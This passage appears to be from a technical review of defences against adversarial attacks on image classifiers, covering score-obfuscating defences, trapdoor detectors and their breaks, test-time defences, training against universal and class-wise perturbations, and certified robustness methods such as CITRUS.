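DLD also leaves the labels unchanged. It makes the displayed margin jump between two branches, one that rises with the true margin and one that falls, so an attacker can't tell whether the true margin is rising or falling. Its lowest accuracy under the four attacks was 60.9%, the highest minimum of the defences in the table. This is only the best result against the four tactics tested, although Fu and colleagues present it as an equilibrium between attacker and defender. As DLD's designers, they also had more reason to look for weaknesses in AAA, a rival defence, than in their own. They acknowledge that DLD has no effect on label-only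 attacks.

They used only Square because Bandits and SignHunter were too weak in their first tests to give meaningful results. UniG's success against five attacks may therefore add less evidence to its success against Square than the number of attacks suggests.

### A shared direction planted on purpose

UniG relies on the shared direction being weak, whereas the trapdoor defence deliberately gives attackers a strong one. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019), by Shan, Wenger and colleagues, proposes training a network so that adding a planted pattern, called a trapdoor, to any image reliably changes the label. An attacker who follows the gradient tends to find this shortcut and produce an image whose hidden activations are similar to those of images with the trapdoor. The defender stores the average activations of images with the trapdoor as a signature and rejects any input whose activations are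 too close to it.

The pattern planted by the trapdoor defence is a universal perturbation that works extremely well on its network, so a direction is not weak merely because all inputs share it. The defence depends on the detector recognising the pattern, and an attacker can defeat it by finding a perturbation that avoids the pattern.

Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, did this for the original version. He measured detection by the AUC, the probability that the detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The defence had a reported AUC of at least 0.97 against earlier attacks. Carlini first maximised the classification loss minus a multiple of the similarity to the signature, which lowered the AUC to 0.46. He then alternated between fooling the classifier and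 evading the detector, and removed the part of each classification step that would make the image easier to detect. This lowered the AUC to 0.02, so the detector nearly always rated the clean image as more suspicious. The work took two and a half hours from when he first looked at the code.

Keeping the signature secret does not help much, because the defence draws ordinary attacks close to it. Carlini points out that an attacker can therefore estimate the signature by running ordinary attacks and averaging the hidden activations they produce.

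A similar approach might work against UniG, although a query attacker cannot see hidden activations. If several attacked images give the same direction, the attacker can estimate it by averaging and then search only at right angles to it. This need not take the many extra queries that Wu and colleagues expected, because the attacker can reuse one estimate in every later attack. Excluding the shared direction would not help if noise also hid the remaining directions.

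Shan, Wenger and colleagues amended their defence by adding randomness and more layers. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues then broke a version that ignores a random sample of neurons when it compares activations, in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021). They had full access to the network and the detector, and set the detector to reject 5% of clean images. Their targeted attack succeeded without detection on 100% of images, compared with the 2% reported for the defence at the same budget. Shan, Wenger and colleagues confirmed that the images evaded their detector.

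### Defences that optimise during use

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tested nine defences that run an optimisation for each input or batch. UniG also works this way but was not among the nine. All nine were less robust than originally reported. The table shows five of them on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| What the defence does | Reported robust accuracy | Re-tested | Same network without it |
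|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts the input to raise confidence in the predicted class | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Corrects the input using other images | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Shifts the input until a detector finds it harmless | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Shifts the input so that altered copies give similar outputs | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Adds noise and removes it with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

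Only the last defence kept a large advantage over the undefended network, and even its accuracy was less than half the reported figure. Most of these tests gave the attacker full access to the network. UniG is not claimed to resist such attackers, so the low figures do not directly apply to it.

The first defence in the table is more relevant. It raises the network's confidence in the class it already predicts, which does not move the decision boundary, so Croce and colleagues conclude that any measured gain must come from obfuscation. High confidence almost everywhere flattens the loss, which causes numerical problems for PGD and for score-based attacks such as Square. They then used RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, with 10,000 queries per image. Accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the defence, so the whole apparent gain had come from its effect on the scores.

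Like UniG, the second defence uses random choices and other images in the batch. Croce and colleagues measured an accuracy of 58.4% when they averaged over the randomness during the attack and 56.4% when they fixed the random seed, compared with 59.4% for the network on its own. The randomness had therefore hidden some of the harm that the optimisation did. The same fixed-seed comparison would be simple to run on UniG.

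### Obfuscated gradients and the uninformed attacker

A defence obfuscates gradients when it makes them useless to an attacker without removing the perturbations that fool the network. Fu and colleagues cite 2018 work by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner that broke many such defences.

UniG does not hide the gradient from an attacker who has the weights and can leave out A. Against an attacker who sees only scores, its stated purpose is to make the inferred gradient differ from the true one while keeping the outputs nearly the same. For this attacker, that is obfuscation, and the protection depends on the attacker not finding a way around the misleading scores.

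Wu and colleagues consider this unlikely because attacker and defender are "double-blind" in practice: neither knows the other's method. But an attacker needs very little knowledge. Sending the same image twice reveals whether the scores are random. An attacker who doesn't know which defence is in place can try all four forms of Square Attack in turn, using at most four times as many queries. The attacker can also practise beforehand by adding published defences to their own network.

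A label-only attack requires no knowledge of how the service alters its scores. Wu and colleagues set such attacks aside because they need many queries. At the price of the commercial image filter mentioned earlier, the 10,000 queries that RayS used would cost about $24 per image. That cost would discourage someone who wants to attack a whole test set, but probably not someone with one valuable target. UniG might still offer some protection, because label-only attacks work close to the decision boundary, where small random changes in the scores can change the label. Wu and colleagues do not report a label-only attack on UniG, and Fu and colleagues did not include UniG in their 2026 comparison.

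It would be easier to settle whether UniG weakens perturbations or hides them. A researcher could compute PGD perturbations on the undefended network and add them to images sent to the defended one. This is the first test Croce and colleagues recommend for test-time defences, and finding the perturbations requires no queries to the defended network. If the perturbations fooled both networks at nearly the same rate, UniG would have hidden the damaging directions without weakening them.

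## Training and certifying models against shared perturbations only

UniG tries to push an attacker who could tailor a perturbation to each image towards a shared direction. An attacker who relies on a sticker on a camera lens is already limited to a shared perturbation, so a defender who faces only this attacker can prepare the model for shared perturbations alone. Mummadi and colleagues cite earlier work in which a universal perturbation hid nearby pedestrians from a segmentation network, an attack that might deceive an emergency braking system.

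Defenders target this weaker threat to preserve clean accuracy. Training against input-specific perturbations also protects a model well against universal ones, but it lowers clean accuracy more than necessary for a defender concerned only with universal perturbations.

### One perturbation per group of images

Ordinary adversarial training minimises a weighted sum of the loss on perturbed images and the loss on clean ones. A defender who cares only about universal perturbations would ideally use the universal risk for the first term, but computing a new universal perturbation for every batch takes too long. The adversarial risk takes less computation to estimate but is stricter than necessary. Shared adversarial training, proposed by Mummadi and colleagues, instead uses the risk when groups of s images share a perturbation, which lies between the universal and adversarial risks.

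1. Split the batch into groups. With 128 images and s = 64, there are two.
2. Run a few steps of PGD on the average loss of each group (four on CIFAR-10), so that all its images share one perturbation.
3. Update the weights on the clean and perturbed images.

Step 2 uses the capped loss described earlier, so that no single image dominates its group.

The method needs one gradient per image per step, as PGD training does, so both took 189 seconds per epoch on CIFAR-10. Two older defences that compute universal perturbations with the per-image correction algorithm took 3,118 and 3,840 seconds and gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

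The researchers measured robustness as the smallest ℓ∞ budget at which a universal perturbation makes the model misclassify 75% of inputs. The table pairs training runs that were equally robust by this measure. The runs on ImageNet used 200 of its classes.

| Data | Training | Clean accuracy | Budget for 75% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 93.25% | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fitted to each image | 89.70% | 38.1 |
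| CIFAR-10 | Groups of 64 | 91.62% | 38.1 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 77.57% | 8.4 |
| ImageNet | Fitted to each image | 66.72% | 28.9 |
| ImageNet | Groups of 32 | 70.04% | 28.9 |

For the same robustness, training against shared perturbations instead of ones fitted to each input reduced the loss of clean accuracy from 3.6 to 1.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and from 10.9 to 7.5 on ImageNet. The advantage is not always this large. Among ImageNet runs with about 75% clean accuracy, training against fitted perturbations reached a budget of 20.2, and training against shared ones reached 19.7.

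The individual figures are also noisy. In one series of CIFAR-10 runs with fitted training, raising the training budget from 22 to 26 lowered measured robustness from 93.3 to 63.8. Across dozens of runs, sharing still generally does better, especially on CIFAR-10.

A perturbation of 38 levels out of 255 is easy to see. Mummadi and colleagues count this as a success because an attacker can no longer fool the model unnoticed. This visibility helps less when nobody looks at the camera's images.

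### One perturbation carried through training

Shafahi and colleagues' universal adversarial training avoids the repeated steps within each batch by keeping a single perturbation δ throughout training and alternating between two updates.

1. Add δ to every image in the batch and update the weights to lower the loss.
2. Compute the average input gradient with the new weights, move every entry of δ by the full budget ε in the direction of its sign, and project.

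Because the step in this version is as large as the budget, an entry that starts at zero can only be −ε, 0 or +ε. With ε = 8, a change in the gradient's sign takes an entry from +8 to 0, and the next step in the same direction takes it to −8. The perturbation can therefore change quickly. Mummadi and colleagues doubted whether a perturbation updated only once per batch could keep up with the changing weights, but the results on CIFAR-10 suggest it keeps up well enough there.

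The table gives the accuracy of wide residual networks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8. The fitted attack is PGD with 20 steps.

| Training | Clean | Universal attack | Fitted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| One-step, fitted to each image | 91.4% | 51.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD, fitted to each image | 87.3% | 86.1% | 45.8% |
| Universal, sign step | 93.5% | 91.8% | 17.2% |
| Universal, Adam optimiser | 94.3% | 91.6% | 2.6% |

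Universal training lowers clean accuracy by one or two points, compared with eight for PGD training, and leaves the network more accurate under universal attack. It takes twice as long as ordinary training, while seven-step PGD training takes about four times as long as universal training.

The last two rows differ by 0.2 points under universal attack but by nearly 15 under fitted attack. High accuracy under universal attack is therefore almost useless for predicting a network's accuracy under fitted attack.

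An attacker without access to the weights does much worse. Perturbations fitted on an undefended network left the universally trained network with 90.0% accuracy. The PGD-trained network is a better substitute, and perturbations fitted on it reduced the universally trained network's accuracy to 70.4%. Universally trained networks are also good substitutes for attacking other models. Perturbations fitted on one reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 22.0%.

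Shafahi and colleagues also tried a faster version that computes both gradients in the same backward pass through the network, so it takes barely longer than ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy stayed at 93.5%, but accuracy under universal attack fell from 91.8% to 86.1%.

The lower-compute version fell further behind the full method on ImageNet, where the researchers trained AlexNet with a perturbation budget of 10. Ordinary training gave 56.4% accuracy on clean images and 3.9% under universal attack. The full method gave 49.5% and 42.0%, and the lower-compute version gave 48.4% and 28.3%. The researchers could not compare these results with adversarial training on input-specific perturbations, because no ImageNet model at the time withstood untargeted input-specific perturbations of that size.

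### One perturbation per class

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, found that a universal perturbation does not affect all classes equally. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it lowered accuracy on every class except "bird". This would happen if the perturbation pushed images towards "bird", and training on perturbed bird images would then do little to make the network more robust.

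They therefore keep one perturbation per class. The true labels are available during training, so each image gets the perturbation for its own class. One pass computes the gradients for the weights and the perturbations, and the algorithm updates both. Because the perturbations can differ between classes, the training problem lies between the universal and input-specific ones.

The table shows results for wide residual networks, again with a budget of 8. Each cell lists clean accuracy, then accuracy under universal attack. ImageNet-10 consists of ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes.

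| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% / 20.2% | 81.9% / 5.4% | 97.6% / 49.6% |
| PGD, fitted to each image | 86.8% / 86.1% | 60.5% / 59.8% | – |
| Universal | 94.4% / 89.8% | 76.0% / 71.8% | 89.0% / 81.3% |
| Class-wise | 94.9% / 94.8% | 77.1% / 74.0% | 91.0% / 90.4% |

The strongest evidence for training against shared perturbations, the weaker threat, comes from CIFAR-100. PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 21 points and class-wise training by about 5, and the class-wise network was also 14 points more accurate than the PGD-trained one under universal attack.

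Benz and colleagues call their defended CIFAR-10 network almost immune because the attack lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. But the attack may have been rather weak, since it left their undefended network with 20.2% accuracy, while the attack by Shafahi and colleagues left a similar network with 9.2%. A stronger attack might also lower the defended network's 94.8% accuracy.

They report neither training times nor accuracy under attacks fitted to individual images. The algorithm computes one joint gradient per batch, so it should take little longer than ordinary training. It may work less well with many classes, because a batch of 128 images from 1,000 classes contains no image for training most of the patterns. The ImageNet test used only ten classes.

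According to Benz and colleagues, an attacker cannot use class-wise perturbations in practice because the true class of a future input is unknown. This is true for an attacker who puts a sticker on a camera. Someone who uploads a photograph of a dog knows its class and could use the perturbation for dogs, but could also fit a perturbation to that particular photograph.

### Adding structure and erasing it

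A test on street scenes by Mummadi and colleagues shows what a model loses when it is trained against shared perturbations only. They fine-tuned a segmentation network on Cityscapes in two ways, choosing settings that gave both versions about the same clean performance (a mean IoU of roughly 45%, down from 49.3%). The table gives the ℓ∞ budget at which their attacks made at least 95% of the output pixels match a fixed target scene.

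| Training | Fitted perturbations | Universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 3 | 20 |
| Fitted to each image | 11 | 63 |
| Groups of five | 6 | 112 |

Compared with fitted training, shared training nearly doubled the budget a universal attacker needs but nearly halved the budget a fitted attacker needs. A universal perturbation needed about 19 times the budget of a fitted one after shared training, and about 6 times after fitted training. The budgets are upper limits from a small test, with 16 images for the universal attack, but the differences are large.

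Mummadi and colleagues suggest an explanation. A perturbation fitted to one image can add parts of the target scene and also erase parts of the original, such as the edges of window sills. A universal perturbation cannot erase anything reliably, because its position relative to the edges differs from image to image, so it has to add a strong pattern instead. A network trained on shared perturbations therefore learns to ignore added patterns but is rarely trained on erased edges. They illustrate this with a pair of perturbations for one image, so the explanation is plausible but largely untested.

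### Repairing a network after training

Many organisations use networks that someone else has trained. In *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) propose a way to repair such a network with at most 5% of the training data. They focus on targeted universal perturbations.

Their method starts from a measurement inside the network. They pass the activations of a layer through a softmax, which turns them into positive numbers pₖ that add up to 1, and compute the entropy

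H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ.

The entropy is high when many units share the activation and low when a few dominate. With four units and natural logarithms, it is 1.39 if each has a share of 0.25, but 0.17 if one has 0.97 and the others 0.01 each.

A universal perturbation hardly changed the entropy in the layers near the input, but in the deepest layers it lowered the entropy so much that perturbed and clean images formed clearly separate groups. On a ResNet-50, the entropy fell from 7.1 to 5.6. If the logarithms are natural, this is equivalent to going from an even spread over about 1,200 units to one over about 280. The perturbation alone also had low entropy, and the entropy of the perturbed images followed it closely. This agrees with the earlier finding that a universal perturbation largely determines the logits by itself.

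Sun and colleagues repair the network as follows.

1. Take a clean image and change it by small gradient steps that lower the entropy of a deep layer, staying within the budget.
2. Fine-tune the weights on both the clean and the low-entropy image, using the correct label for each.

The method never computes a universal perturbation and can be used without knowing the attacker's target. It fits the low-entropy changes to each image, so it is a kind of adversarial training in which the perturbation lowers the entropy instead of raising the loss.

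The tests covered seven networks on five image datasets, with eight targeted universal perturbations per network and mostly an ℓ∞ budget of 10. On average, the repair lowered the targeted success rate from 79.4% to 2.8% and raised accuracy under attack from 12.6% to 69.3%. It reduced clean accuracy by about two points and took 19 minutes. After the repair, perturbations from four other attacks, including a visible patch covering 2% of the image, had success rates below 3%.

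TRADES, a form of adversarial training, gave higher accuracy under attack than Democratic Training on six of the networks (81.6% compared with about 67%), but it lowered clean accuracy by 11 points.

Most of these figures overstate the repair's effect, because the attacker had computed the perturbations on the network before it was repaired. Sun and colleagues also ran the main attack directly on six repaired networks. The targeted success rate averaged 23.6% and reached 40.9% on one network. This is far below the roughly 80% before the repair, but about eight times the headline figure. Accuracy under these new attacks averaged 48.6%.

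They also tried an attacker who knows about the defence and keeps the entropy from falling. This attack succeeded at most 0.1% of the time on the repaired ResNet-50 at every setting. However, one setting gives entropy no weight, which makes it the ordinary attack, and a fresh ordinary attack on the same repaired network succeeded on 11.5% of images. The most likely explanation is that the attacker again computed the perturbations on the unrepaired network. A proper test would require an entropy-aware attack on the repaired network.

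Untargeted perturbations are harder to remove. The repair lowered their average fooling rate from 90.7% to 30.0%, but the rate was still 55.9% on a VGG-19. On that network, entropy did not separate clean images from those with untargeted perturbations, so the method had less information to use. Sun and colleagues leave other kinds of attack, including fitted ones, to future work.

### Why separate proofs are too pessimistic

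All the accuracies under attack given so far are upper limits. Certification proves a lower limit, a value that accuracy cannot fall below under any perturbation within the budget.

Interval bound propagation is a simple way to certify a prediction on a single input. It starts with the range of values each pixel can take, computes the lowest and highest value each unit in the next layer could take, and continues layer by layer to the output. If the lowest possible score of the true class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, no perturbation within the pixel ranges can change the prediction.

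The ranges tend to be too wide because the method does not track how values depend on each other. If one unit equals 2 + δ and another 1 + δ, with δ between −1 and 1, their difference is always 1. But the method uses only their separate ranges, 1 to 3 and 0 to 2, which allow a difference as low as −1. Such errors build up from layer to layer.

Certifying each input separately leaves out a similar dependence between inputs. In the two-class linear classifier described earlier, half the inputs scored 3 and half −3, and the attacker could move a score by up to 5. A perturbation fitted to any one of these inputs can flip its classification, so separate checks certify none of them. But a shared perturbation adds the same amount t to every score. The margins of the two groups become 3 + t and 3 − t, which add up to 6, so they cannot both be negative and at least one group stays correctly classified.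 No shared perturbation can therefore lower the accuracy below 50%, although the separate checks give a guarantee of 0%.

Relational verification keeps this dependence by using the same δ for every input. One way to do so has three steps.

1. For each input i, find a linear function aᵢ · δ + bᵢ that never exceeds the true margin for any δ within the budget. Linear relaxation does this by enclosing each nonlinear unit between straight lines.
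2. Define a variable zᵢ that may be 1 only if aᵢ · δ + bᵢ is zero or less, and is 0 otherwise.
3. Search for the single δ that makes the sum of the zᵢ as large as possible.

The largest sum is the greatest number of inputs that one perturbation could fool, according to the bounds. Dividing it by n, the total number of inputs, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the certified accuracy. The search is a mixed-integer linear program because the zᵢ are integers and the entries of δ are continuous.

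In *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* (2023), Zeng, Shi and colleagues combine linear relaxation and mixed-integer programming in what they describe as the first method for certifying robustness against universal perturbations. They also derive error bounds for the whole population of inputs from a randomly drawn batch, and use the certificates to compare models and defences.

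### Training a network that allows a proof

Xu and Singh used a later refinement of this approach to certify five test images at a time, then averaged the results over the whole test set. The average is a valid lower limit on accuracy under a perturbation shared by all test images. It may be too low, because each group of five can have a different worst perturbation.

They also developed a training method, CITRUS, that makes such proofs easier. It builds on SABR, which computes an adversarial perturbation for an image and then propagates a small box around the perturbed image instead of the full range. For each batch, CITRUS does the following.

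1. Compute an adversarial perturbation for every image.
2. Add to each image the perturbations of all the other images in the batch, but not its own.
3. Propagate a small box around each of these perturbed images and compute the loss for the worst scores within the box.
4. Add up the losses and update the weights.

If a shared perturbation fools image A and at least one other image, it is among the perturbations that fool that other image, so training A against the other images' perturbations is meant to cover it. If the perturbation for image B does not affect A, it adds hardly any loss, and training the network to resist it reduces accuracy only slightly. The small boxes used in training cover only some of the relevant perturbations, so the guarantee comes from the verifier run after training.

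The number of boxes grows with the square of the batch size, from 20 for a batch of five to 90 for a batch of ten. Larger batches raised certified accuracy at first and then had little effect, while clean accuracy tended to fall.

The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8. IBP (interval bound propagation) and TAPS are both certified training methods for input-specific perturbations.

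| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified against shared perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, fitted to each image | 87.25% | 0.0% |
| Universal | 94.28% | 0.87% |
| Class-wise | 94.91% | 1.51% |
| IBP | 48.94% | 39.05% |
| SABR | 52.38% | 41.57% |
| TAPS | 52.82% | 40.90% |
| CITRUS | 63.12% | 39.88% |
| CITRUS with each image's own perturbation added | 50.24% | 40.06% |

Leaving out each image's own perturbation during training raised clean accuracy by nearly 13 points and lowered certified accuracy by only 0.18 points. This is the clearest measurement of what a defender gains by ignoring input-specific attacks.

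CITRUS's gain is almost entirely in clean accuracy. SABR, which trains against perturbations fitted to each input, still has slightly higher certified accuracy against shared ones. In two easier settings, CITRUS beat TAPS on both clean and certified accuracy. With a budget of 2 on CIFAR-10, CITRUS had 83.45% clean and 66.98% certified accuracy, compared with 79.76% and 66.62% for TAPS. With a budget of 1 on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, CITRUS had 35.62% and 26.27%, compared with 28.98% and 24.71% for TAPS.

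Networks from universal and class-wise training may be hard to fool despite their low certified figures. Universal training gave 91.6% accuracy under attack at the same clean accuracy of about 94.3%. If the networks are comparable, the true worst-case accuracy lies between 0.87% and 91.6%, and the verifier cannot narrow that range because its bounds are loose on networks that were not trained for it. A defender who wants a proof has to accept a clean accuracy of about 63%, well below the accuracy that universally trained networks keep under the strongest universal attacks tried on them.

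None of these methods protects a model against an attacker who can fit a perturbation to each input. Xu and Singh warn that where such attacks are feasible, their certificate could give practitioners "a false sense of security".
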